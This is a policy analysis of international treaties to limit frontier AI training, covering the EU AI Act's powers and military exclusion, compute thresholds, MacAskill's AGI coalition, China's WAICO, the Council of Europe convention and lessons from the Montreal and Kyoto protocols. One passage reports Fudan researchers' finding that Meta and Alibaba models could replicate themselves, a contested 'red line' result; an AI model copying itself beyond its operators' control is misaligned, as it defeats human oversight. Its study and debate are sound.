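Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary with access to the source code. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, order its withdrawal or require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

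A treaty body could build on these powers, but they don't include the power to license or ban training runs. Removing a model from the European market also would not remove it from other markets. The EU would need new legislation to enforce a training limit like the one in MIRI's draft.

Military work is a larger gap. Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company does the work. Recital 24 bases the military exclusion partly on the EU's founding treaty, under which national security remains each member state's sole responsibility. When EU governments approved the human rights convention, they told the Commission to avoid discussing national security uses at its meetings.

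So the Union could promise that civilian developers in France would obey a limit, but not that the French defence ministry would. The AI Office would have no authority to inspect a model that the ministry trained on its own computers for purely military use, whatever the model's size. France would have to accept the limit and inspections for its own military work, probably by joining the treaty alongside the Union. This separate consent would matter even more because France has a veto on the Security Council.

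The boundary could cause disputes even among states acting in good faith. National security is hard to separate from public security, as a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog points out. A developer might also train a general-purpose model under a defence contract and later sell a civilian version. The Act would cover the civilian version, but only after the training run that the treaty was supposed to control had ended.

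*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exclusions like the EU's recur across the countries in its sample, and that governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents. Trager and colleagues also exclude military and intelligence systems, because they expect arms control to take longer. This exclusion would make their design easier to start, but the design could not guarantee that nobody was training a dangerous model.

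### When equivalent rules are not equivalent

By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion word fragments takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × (8.3 × 10¹²) = 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is half the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, but five times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens to this training run |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
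| Example licence from Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs a licence |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | No presumption of systemic risk; the ordinary duties for general-purpose models apply if the developer releases it in the EU |

If the EU joined a treaty with MIRI's limit, it could argue that its own system gave equivalent protection because the Commission may classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify this. But MIRI aims to prevent dangerous models from existing at all, which no test on a finished model can achieve. Testing before release might be enough if the treaty aimed only to keep such models away from the public. Functional equivalence makes sense when several methods can reach the same result, but here the required result is the limit itself, and the EU's threshold is ten times higher.

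Someone would have to rule on the EU's claim. If the EU ruled on its own claim, the exemption would be as wide as the EU wanted. Other members could each decide for themselves, as the US aviation regulator does, but then the states with the biggest markets would have the most influence. A central body would be more neutral, although its members might vote on political grounds. Comparing whole legal systems is also slow. The EU makes similar judgements about other countries' data protection laws, and Turobov and colleagues count only 16 positive decisions after seven years of its current privacy regulation.

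Supporters of regional administration have a good reply, which is to put the minimum rules in the treaty. Every region would have to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require notice of smaller runs above a stated size, and admit central inspectors on request. Regions could set stricter rules and choose their own agencies, penalties and appeal procedures. The central body would then check whether a region enforced a known limit, which is far easier than deciding whether two different regulatory systems were equally safe. The drawback is that a region that wanted a higher limit would gain only control over administration.

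Regional law would also have to stay in line with the treaty as either one changed. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, less than two years after the Act entered into force, so a certificate based on the original text would already have needed review. Changes to the central limits could cause a bigger problem. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate MIRI's researchers cite, a region that took two years to adopt a lower limit would by then be enforcing one about nine times too high. The treaty could avoid this by making each new central limit binding at once and giving regions time only to adjust their own procedures.

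## The case for blocs that govern themselves

Supporters of a uniform treaty and supporters of regional administration both want a central authority with the final say. Supporters of self-governing blocs argue that states should not wait for such an authority, and perhaps should not submit to one even if it is created. The alternatives range from a loose patchwork of institutions to a coalition that keeps frontier AI for itself.

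### Overlapping institutions

Political scientists use the term regime complex for a set of partly overlapping institutions that deal with the same subject, with none ranking above the others. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace applied the idea to AI in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They expected several institutions with different members and tasks rather than a single world body.

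In a regime complex, a bloc doesn't need an exemption because no central body has the authority to refuse it one. The bloc follows the rules of the institutions it has joined. Willing states can start at once, and if one institution fails, the others carry on. The drawback is that states can choose the institution with the weakest rules, and there may be some tasks that no institution takes on, as has been the case so far with limits on training.

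The institutions also overlap less than the theory might suggest. The US State Department leads Pax Silica, an initiative on AI and supply-chain security with 25 signatories, while China leads the new World AI Cooperation Organization. RUSI's October 2026 commentary *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reports that only one Pax Silica signatory, Kazakhstan, also belonged to the Chinese-led body. Kazakhstan wanted technology from both powers and a say in the rules. Most of these countries still meet at the UN, but two groups with only one shared member look more like rival camps than a patchwork.

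### A coalition that exempts itself

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a more drastic plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A coalition of democracies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Its members would ban frontier training outside the project. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the US-led satellite consortium founded in 1964, which began with a small group of countries and let others join later. He describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

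Nine countries would be founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. China, the EU and Taiwan could all join later as ordinary members.

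| Status | Main duty | What the country gets |
|---|---|---|
| Founding member | Invest, and train above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval | Votes, profits, and access to switches that can shut down the project's data centres |
| Other member | The same | Votes and profits in proportion to its investment, and the right to buy frontier chips |
| Outsider in good standing | No unapproved training above 10²⁷ FLOP, and no cyberattacks or other aggression against members | A small share of profits, paid access to some models, and trade in AI products |
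| Outsider not in good standing | None | No AI-related trade with members |

Usually a treaty sets a limit and then lets a bloc exceed it, but here the bloc would write the limit, run the one project designed to exceed it, and decide which outsiders were in good standing. The United States would hold just over half the votes.

The limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is high. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 100,000 chips would need about 116 days to reach it. Most countries could therefore promise to stay below it without giving up anything they had planned, but China would be giving up much more.

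MacAskill's summary and his draft treaty differ on how exclusive the project would be. In the summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty would let a member train above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and could verify that the new model could not automate AI research. The project would then be licensing work that might compete with its own, so it would have an obvious reason to refuse approval.

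Outsiders in good standing would share 10 per cent of the project's equity with other compliant countries. Half of this would be divided equally among them and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, one with 3 per cent of their combined population would receive (5% ÷ 180) + (3% × 5%), or about 0.18 per cent. If the project made $100 billion a year in profit, that country's share would be about $180 million. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. But under the draft treaty only members could buy frontier chips, so even a compliant outsider would depend on the coalition for its most advanced computing.

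MacAskill prefers a project governed by a bloc to one led by the UN because he thinks it is more feasible, would require fewer concessions to authoritarian governments, and would be less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. He also wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence, since that country might become a world dictatorship. Members would therefore hold separate parts of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

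These safeguards would protect founders from each other but do much less for everyone else. MacAskill accepts that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. If a central authority is dangerous because it would hold too much power, a coalition with a near-monopoly on AGI has a similar problem. MacAskill lists the concentration of power among his main worries.

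The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would have a similar exemption. Only the consortium would be allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. It would do cautious research at a highly secure site, whereas MacAskill's coalition would pay companies to carry out training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. He wants the coalition to be far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments.

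The two plans would also leave developers outside the exempt project with very different amounts of freedom. In Miotti and Wasil's version of the consortium, the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's. Only the consortium could train the 400-billion-parameter model in the first example, which takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while any company could train it under MacAskill's plan.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

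China has started the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

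SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's first 37 members. None belongs to the EU or the G7. Seven of the 11 members of ASEAN are on the list, though not Singapore, which has proposed its own UN convention. ASEAN would therefore struggle to act as one bloc in a contest between Chinese and Western institutions.

Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has examined WAICO's founding agreement article by article. WAICO covers only civilian AI, and its purposes include wider access to AI, a "non-discriminatory environment" for developing it, and joint work on its risks. It would match countries that need AI technology with suppliers, train officials, encourage open-source development and coordinate national rules and technical standards. None of the functions Magliveras lists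 involves inspecting data centres, licensing developers or limiting training.

Any state may apply to join, and no member has a veto. A council of all members tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. At least two-thirds of the membership must attend. With 38 members, the quorum is 26, and 18 votes could pass a decision if all 26 voted. A minority of members could therefore decide for the whole organisation, and China could in principle lose a vote at a body it proposed and hosts. China's influence is more likely to come from technology and money than from its vote, since many members have limited AI capabilities of their own.

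The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified it on 6 November 2026, and Russia's government accepted it later that month. The Russian site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two. If WAICO started with three members, two would be enough for a meeting. Magliveras warns that WAICO could then become little more than a bilateral arrangement.

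Analysts at CEIAS, a central European institute that studies Asia, call China's bid for leadership in AI governance "more aspirational than impactful" so far. This seems fair, though they also warn Europe not to dismiss the bid. WAICO could matter for frontier AI even if it never sets a limit. If its members came to rely on Chinese models and standards, they would have less to lose by staying out of a treaty led by Western countries.

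### What Washington and Beijing accept

The US government openly opposes central authority, as Kratsios's warning to the Security Council showed. At a UN dialogue on AI in July 2026, US representatives had also argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to a Reuters report summarised in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

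However, Washington wants to organise other countries. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed exporting American chips, models and standards to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. Pax Silica also fits this approach, in which the United States would lead a bloc without answering to a world body.

China's official position appears much more favourable to a central authority. Its government described AI as "an international public good" in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and WAICO's agreement commits the organisation to promoting convergence with the UN's work. President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the same event, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed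 by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

But a country can support the UN without accepting its orders. SESEC traces WAICO to China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which combined a role for the UN with respect for national sovereignty. A dialogue in Geneva or a training programme in Shanghai is consistent with both principles, but a UN inspector who could stop a training run in Hangzhou might not respect national sovereignty. China has not accepted such a power in WAICO's agreement.

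The two leading AI powers disagree about the UN's role, but neither has offered to put its own frontier developers under a central authority. This is the best practical argument for self-governing blocs. However, it rests on governments' positions in 2026, which supporters of a uniform treaty expect to change as the danger becomes clearer.

### When another country controls the models

Countries without leading developers have another reason to want their own bloc. The US directive of June 2026 was aimed at foreign nationals, but it left everyone without two Anthropic models for 18 days. A Canadian bank or a Belgian hospital that had built its software around one of these models would have needed a replacement at short notice, and its own government could have done nothing about it.

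A central treaty body might not have helped either, because the treaties proposed by MIRI and others would control dangerous training without requiring anyone to keep selling the resulting models. A bloc with its own developer would at least have had a substitute. The directive gave supporters of the Paris Peace Forum's plan for shared frontier models a concrete example of dependence.

Building that capacity would be slow and expensive. By the Forum's figures, the United States has about 15 times as much AI computing capacity as the EU. A European model much weaker than its American rivals would keep hospitals and banks running but give Europe little influence over frontier AI.

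A more modest aim is to find out what the leading companies have built. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, urges Canada and the EU to jointly demand this information at their Montreal summit. The most capable models are often unreleased, so a government that tests only public products may learn about a dangerous capability too late. By late October, 29 countries and the European Commission had backed the Finnish–Norwegian appeal. But as Bello points out, governments can't respond when a company crosses a capability threshold unless they have defined the threshold and know it has been crossed.

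This demand needs cooperation from the country where the developers are based, but it doesn't need a world authority. Canada and the EU could require developers to share information as a condition of selling in their markets. They would have less leverage over a company that used its best model only internally and sold nothing based on it.

### Would self-governing blocs race each other?

The main objection to all these plans is that separate blocs would race to build powerful AI and neglect safety. Suppose thorough testing of a new model takes six months. A bloc with an eight-month lead could run the tests and still be two months ahead, but one with a one-month lead would end up five months behind. Its leaders might therefore skip most of the tests even if they understood the danger, and the other bloc's leaders would face the same pressure.

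MacAskill proposes giving one coalition a large lead. If its members combined their money, chips and researchers, they could pause without losing that lead, perhaps for a few months at a time. But rivals would see the lead as a threat, and might steal the weights, attack data centres or take fewer safety precautions to catch up. MacAskill acknowledges that leaving out China "could lead to racing or conflict", and he offers benefits to compliant outsiders partly to prevent this.

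That offer would probably satisfy a small country more easily than China. If China stayed outside the coalition, it would have to give up unapproved training above 10²⁷ FLOP, go without frontier chips from members and trust the coalition's promises about sovereignty. If it joined, it would be part of a project in which the United States had a majority. The threat of losing AI trade would also be weaker if China could trade with dozens of WAICO members. If both blocs tried to make themselves indispensable, each would weaken the other's sanctions.

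Even friendly blocs might use the threat of a race as a bargaining tool. MacAskill suggests that democracies outside the United States could build their own AI capacity, an "Airbus for AGI", and threaten to move faster or sell model weights to China unless Washington shared control. This might make the United States more willing to compromise. But if it refused, its allies would have to either back down or carry out the threat, which would mean doing what the coalition was supposed to prevent.

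Defenders of self-governing blocs can reply that companies and countries are already racing, and that no central authority exists to stop them. A coalition would replace several competitors with one. Ten developers form 45 pairs of rivals (10 × 9 ÷ 2), while two blocs form only one. Two governments can also talk directly, as the United States and China did when they agreed on a channel for AI incidents. These are real advantages, but the remaining rivals would have armies and far more money than any company. Having fewer competitors would reduce the danger only if the blocs could agree on limits and keep to them.

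Their record on keeping limits is not encouraging. Bello notes that in 2025 Washington revoked a rule requiring developers to report models trained above a set amount of compute. China's draft rules on generative AI covered unreleased systems, but the final 2023 version exempted them. Both examples show how easily a government can loosen its own rules when it needs nobody else's consent, though neither proves that one country was reacting to the other.

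Two blocs would also need to agree on when a model had become dangerous. Bello reports that researchers at Fudan University found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" because they could replicate themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. The two groups were in the same city and had no treaty at stake. American and Chinese testers would have much stronger reasons to disagree, and they would often be unable to examine each other's models.

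Self-governing blocs could agree on common tests and let each other's inspectors in without creating a world authority, but each would have to give up some of the independence that made self-government attractive. They could start by giving advance notice of large training runs, as Scher and colleagues suggest, and by posting a few inspectors at each other's largest data centres. If the United States or China refused even these steps, the other would have to plan for an AI race.

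## Whether exemptions bring in states that would stay out

A treaty, however strict, does not bind a state that refuses to join it. If an exemption persuades a powerful bloc to accept half of the rules, the world may be safer than if the bloc accepts none. But the bloc might have joined without the exemption, and once it has special terms, other members may demand them too.

### Strict rules and wide membership

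Political scientists often describe a trade-off between a treaty's breadth, meaning how many states join, and its depth, meaning how far it makes them depart from what they would have done anyway. States comply with most treaties, but George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that this is often because the treaties have little depth. A bloc with a generous exemption from an AI treaty could likewise comply fully while its developers carried on as before.

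In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the same three authors argued that a treaty can end up deeper if the keenest states start it and admit others later, because the founders can set strict rules before the less willing states arrive. On this view, a treaty on frontier AI should offer no exemptions at first, and reluctant blocs should join when they are ready for the full rules. But this takes time, and the early years would be dangerous if the absent states included the leading developers.

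Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that the trade-off arises only if every member must follow the same rule. A single limit has to suit the least willing member, so each reluctant newcomer weakens it. If members can accept different limits, a newcomer can take on light duties while the others keep heavy ones. This is probably the best theoretical argument for exemptions, but it would hold for frontier AI only if existing members kept their heavy duties after a rival got lighter ones.

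In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos draws on a random sample of 234 agreements to link flexible treaty terms, such as time limits, escape clauses and withdrawal rights, to the problems that states face, including uncertainty about the future. A government that can't predict how a treaty will affect it may still join if it can adjust or leave later. Uncertainty is especially high for frontier AI. However, most of these terms are temporary or open to every member, unlike a permanent exemption for one bloc.

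### When an exemption pays

Invented figures can show what a treaty can gain and lose by granting an exemption. Suppose a treaty covers 70 per cent of the world's frontier computing capacity, and a bloc with another 20 per cent will join only if it can apply the rules at half strength. Effective coverage is the sum, across members, of each member's share of capacity multiplied by the strength of its rules.

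| Situation | Calculation | Effective coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The bloc stays out | 70% × 1 | 70% |
| The bloc joins at half strength | 70% + (20% × 0.5) | 80% |
| Members holding 25% then obtain the same terms | 45% + (45% × 0.5) | 67.5% |

The exemption first adds 10 percentage points, but after the imitation the treaty covers less than it did before the bloc joined.

More generally, let *s* be the strength of the exempt bloc's rules (from 0 to 1), *e* the bloc's share of capacity, and *m* the share held by existing members that obtain the same terms. The bloc adds s·e to the coverage. The imitators drop from full strength to *s*, which subtracts (1 − s)·m. The exemption therefore pays when

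s·e > (1 − s)·m.

At half strength, the gain disappears once the imitators hold as much capacity as the newcomer. At 80 per cent strength, the exemption in the example would raise coverage even if every member copied it, since 90 per cent of capacity at 0.8 gives coverage of 72 per cent. At a quarter strength, the exemption would reduce coverage if imitators held 7 per cent of capacity. Negotiators should therefore care at least as much about how weak the special terms are as about how big the bloc is.

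The formula assumes that the bloc would otherwise stay out. A government that plans to join anyway has good reason to hide this while it bargains. If the bloc would accept the full rules with probability *q*, the expected gain from the exemption falls from s·e to (s − q)·e. With a 30 per cent chance, the gain in the example is only 4 points, and imitators holding 8 per cent of capacity would cancel it. An exemption can also fail to bring anyone in. The League of Nations recognised the Monroe Doctrine, and the United States still stayed out.

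Coverage is a misleading measure if one breach is enough for disaster, as the weakest-link argument assumes. Suppose training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP are dangerous and the exempt bloc has a limit of 10²⁶. The bloc has accepted a limit, but it still permits dangerous runs of up to 10²⁶ FLOP, so its rules give almost no protection against disaster. A bloc with a small share of the world's capacity isn't necessarily safe either, because a single dangerous project may need only a fraction of that share.

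The earlier example of yearly risks gives a better test. There, a bloc outside the treaty added a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe to the general regime's 1 per cent, for a total of 5.95 per cent. If an exemption brought the bloc in and cut its risk to 3 per cent, the total would fall to 1 − (0.99 × 0.97), or 3.97 per cent. But if a group of existing members then took the same terms and added a separate 3 per cent, the total would be

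1 − (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.97) = 6.85%.

The world would then be in more danger than if the bloc had never joined, however little computing capacity the imitators had.

### What states demanded from the Council of Europe

The nearest real test for AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, which also covers democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, including all 27 EU members. It opened the convention for signature in September 2024, after negotiations that also involved the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan.

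Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructed the talks from documents and seven interviews, including one with a government negotiator and one with a European Commission representative. He found that the Commission and the United States dominated the talks. Many EU governments and the Commission said openly that they preferred broad participation to an ambitious text that few countries would accept.

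The EU could accept a weaker convention because it was writing the AI Act at the same time. Its officials knew that compliance with the Act would satisfy the convention, so weakening the convention would not weaken the rules in Europe. The Commission slowed the negotiations until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022. A bloc with its own strict law has less reason to insist on a strict treaty and may accept a weaker one to gain more members.

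The sharpest dispute concerned private companies. The Commission wanted the convention to cover them by default and let states opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf. The Biden administration had little authority from Congress to regulate other companies' use of AI, so it insisted that the convention cover them only in states that opted in. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the US position.

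The American side mostly won. Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe's treaty (2024), each party must address the risks from private companies' AI, either by applying the convention's main obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell calls this an exemption for most private-sector activity, which slightly overstates it, because no party may ignore the private sector. But the second option is weak, since the Council of Europe (2024) says in its explanatory report that a party need not pass any new laws and may rely on voluntary measures.

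The Commission secured a requirement that each party declare which option it has chosen. Norway declared that it will apply the main obligations to private companies, while Ukraine declared that it will take other measures. The EU says it will apply the obligations through the AI Act. Parties can change their declarations at any time, so a state that starts with the stricter option can switch to the looser one without anyone's consent.

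The roles were reversed on national security. EU governments insisted on keeping it out of the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention. US officials at first wanted it covered. They argued that states with poor human rights records, such as China, could then join only if they accepted limits on their security services. So the US was willing to make this part of the treaty stricter even to keep some countries out.

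The EU and other states refused to change their position, and the United States conceded. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. Article 3 separately excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and keep it in the laboratory, and most of the convention would not apply, whichever option its government had chosen.

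### Signatures without ratifications

The concessions brought in signatures. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories in late October 2026.

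Only the EU had ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU completed ratification at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). None of the four states that had demanded the choice on private companies had ratified. Hoxtell thought it highly unlikely that the United States would ratify under President Trump, who had rescinded the executive order on AI that shaped the American position.

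So far, negotiators have weakened the text for everyone and gained none of these four as a member. It may be too early to judge, since the United States took about five years to ratify the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime. But five years would be too long to wait for a leading developer to join a frontier AI treaty. The American case also shows the danger of making a permanent concession to a government that may soon leave office. Drafters could reduce this danger by making an exemption lapse if the state that asked for it has not ratified by a fixed date.

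The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's way of joining makes this slightly harder, because EU governments decided that only the Union should become a party. It therefore counts as one ratification instead of 27, and none of the three can come from an EU member unless that decision changes. That leaves 19 of the Council's 46 members that could provide the three, and 15 of those have signed. Even if enough of them ratified in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before April 2027, because the waiting period is at least three months.

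### The clause for EU members

Article 27 of the convention also contains a disconnection clause, which has EU members apply EU law among themselves "without prejudice to the object and purpose" of the convention. The convention must still apply in full between EU members and other parties.

The explanatory report justifies the clause by the EU's increasing integration, particularly on AI rules. It does not name the delegation that asked for the clause, but the EU is the most likely source because it has requested similar clauses in other Council of Europe treaties since the late 1980s.

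The clause currently has almost no effect within the EU because no member state plans to become a party in its own right, though it would become more important if member states joined later. It could matter sooner for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which have signed the convention and follow many EU rules as participants in the single market. The clause applies to such countries to the extent that those rules bind them.

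Critics object mainly that these clauses treat parties unequally. In a 2006 study of conflicts between treaties, the UN's International Law Commission noted that other parties might see disconnection clauses as creating double standards or find them confusing. Every party signs the same text, but some can replace part of it with rules that only they can change. The EU ratified the AI convention in May 2026, promising to carry it out through the AI Act. Two months later it amended the Act, and other signatories had no vote on the change.

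The EU and its members answered these complaints in a declaration on the Council of Europe's 2005 convention against human trafficking. They said that the clause reflects the Union's structure, because member states have transferred some powers to it and cannot apply separate rules to each other in those areas. They added that the clause takes no rights from countries outside the EU, since the convention applies fully in dealings with them.

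This is a good answer when a treaty mainly governs dealings between pairs of countries. If Canada asks France for help with a trafficking investigation, Canada has little reason to care which rules France and Germany use with each other. A limit on training is different, because Canada would care how large a model French and German companies could build even if neither country ever dealt with Canada about it. Applying the treaty fully "with other parties" would do little about a danger that comes from inside the bloc. In a frontier AI treaty, other members could accept a disconnection clause for administrative procedures, but they would need the treaty's training limit to apply inside the EU whatever EU law said.

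### How the ozone treaty reached every country

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent. It let developing countries delay the cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person. Every UN member state eventually joined.

The delay was a carefully designed exemption. It depended on a country's consumption of the chemicals, had a fixed length, and led to the same duties that richer countries already had. But it was not enough by itself to bring in China and India, which stayed out in 1987 even though both qualified for the ten-year delay. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties had agreed in London in 1990 to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. The delay, the fund and the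 trade restrictions all helped to bring countries in.

An AI treaty could copy the money and trade pressure more easily than the delay. MIRI's draft already restricts chip sales to non-members, and a fund could pay for inspectors or give poorer countries access to safe models. A ten-year delay would be harder to copy because training a dangerous model could take far less compute by the time it ended. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ in ten years (10²⁴ ÷ 3¹⁰), which sixteen H100 chips could perform in under 20 minutes. The trend may not last that long, but even a short delay could matter. A delay would be safest for countries with no prospect of training frontier models before it ended, but their absence from the treaty would also matter least.

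The protocol also had special terms for the European Community, the EU's predecessor. Its members could meet their consumption limits jointly, though not their production limits, as long as their combined consumption stayed within what the treaty allowed. These terms took effect only if the Community and all its member states joined, so no country could benefit from the shared limit while staying outside the treaty. Drafters could apply the same condition to AI. The EU would get no special terms until every member state had accepted the treaty for its own military work, a commitment the Union cannot make for them.

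### The EU's shared target under Kyoto

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol took joint fulfilment further. The EU, then with 15 members, promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 8 per cent below their 1990 level over 2008 to 2012. Its governments then divided this target unequally. Luxembourg had to cut emissions by 28 per cent, Germany and Denmark by 21 per cent, and the United Kingdom by 12.5 per cent. France had to hold its emissions level, while Spain could increase them by 15 per cent, Greece by 25 per cent and Portugal by 27 per cent.

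Portugal would probably have rejected an 8 per cent cut of its own, because it was poorer and expected its economy to grow. Germany could accept a larger cut, partly because old factories in the east had closed after reunification. The shared target let both accept the same treaty without weakening the EU's total. On average, the 15 countries reduced their emissions by nearly 12 per cent over the period, against a target of 8 per cent.

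Under Kyoto, if the EU met its total emissions target, each member counted as having met its own obligation, even if it had emitted more than its national share. If the EU missed the target, each member was responsible for its own share, together with the EU itself. The governments had to register how they had divided the target when they ratified, so they couldn't rearrange the shares later to hide a failure. The shared target did not cover the ten countries that joined the EU in 2004, because a change in the bloc's membership could not alter existing commitments.

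These rules would be useful in an AI treaty. Without the rule on membership, for example, a bloc could extend its special terms to a new country just by admitting it. Kyoto's penalty would be much less useful. It required a country that emitted too much to make up the excess, plus another 30 per cent, in the next period, but a bloc can't make up for having trained a dangerous model by training less the following year.

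The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol, partly because of a different exemption. The treaty set no emission limits for developing countries, including China and India. In July 1997, five months before the final negotiations, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would bind the United States without also setting new commitments for developing countries in the same period. President George W. Bush cited the exemption when he rejected the protocol in 2001. The protocol therefore did not bind a country that had produced about 36 per cent of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

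The formula needs another term to deal with this, because an exemption that brings in one group can drive out another. If existing or likely members with share *l* refuse to take part because of it, the exemption pays only when

s·e > (1 − s)·m + l.

In the earlier example, where the bloc adds 10 points, the exemption would reduce coverage if it drove away states with more than 10 per cent of capacity, even if nobody copied it. By the Paris Peace Forum's figures, the United States has about 75 per cent of AI computing capacity and China about 15 per cent. The United States would probably object to special terms for China, and if those terms kept it out, the treaty would lose far more capacity than China would add. Special terms for the EU, which has 5 per cent, could not bring in enough capacity to make up for losing either country.

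### A right to leave instead of an exemption

A hesitant bloc might accept the full rules if it knew it could leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how a cap on training compute should end. He imagines that China and the members of NATO have agreed to a cap like MIRI's, while some less capable states remain outside. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when the members could safely relax the cap. If they could not agree on its proposals by the end of the term, they could extend the treaty for two more years or end it.

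A member could also leave earlier, after four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke derives the notice period from the time it takes to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a state outside the treaty obtained enough chips and began to build, members that gave notice at that point could be free of the cap by the time the building was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied. MIRI's draft would require 12 months.

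A large advantage of withdrawal rights over exemptions is that the rules stay the same for everyone who remains. Suppose the bloc with 20 per cent of capacity would accept full-strength rules if it had a right to leave, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it would use that right. Expected coverage would be 70 + (20 × 0.7), or 84 per cent, compared with 80 per cent under the half-strength exemption. But existing members would have the same right. If each of them had a 10 per cent chance of leaving, expected coverage would be (70 × 0.9) + (20 × 0.7), or 77 per cent. That would still be better than the 70 per cent without the bloc, but slightly worse than the 80 per cent under an exemption that nobody copied.

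Such averages make withdrawal rights look better than they are, because states don't leave at random. A government is most likely to leave when it sees a chance to gain a decisive lead, or fears that someone else is about to, which is when the treaty is most needed. It could also prepare during the notice period. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, so once the four months' notice ended, the remaining members might have no further warning.

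States have withdrawn from past treaties because the treaties stood in the way of something they wanted to do. North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Many states still don't recognise its withdrawal, but this did not stop the test. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build the missile defences that the treaty banned. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when it was on course to miss its target.

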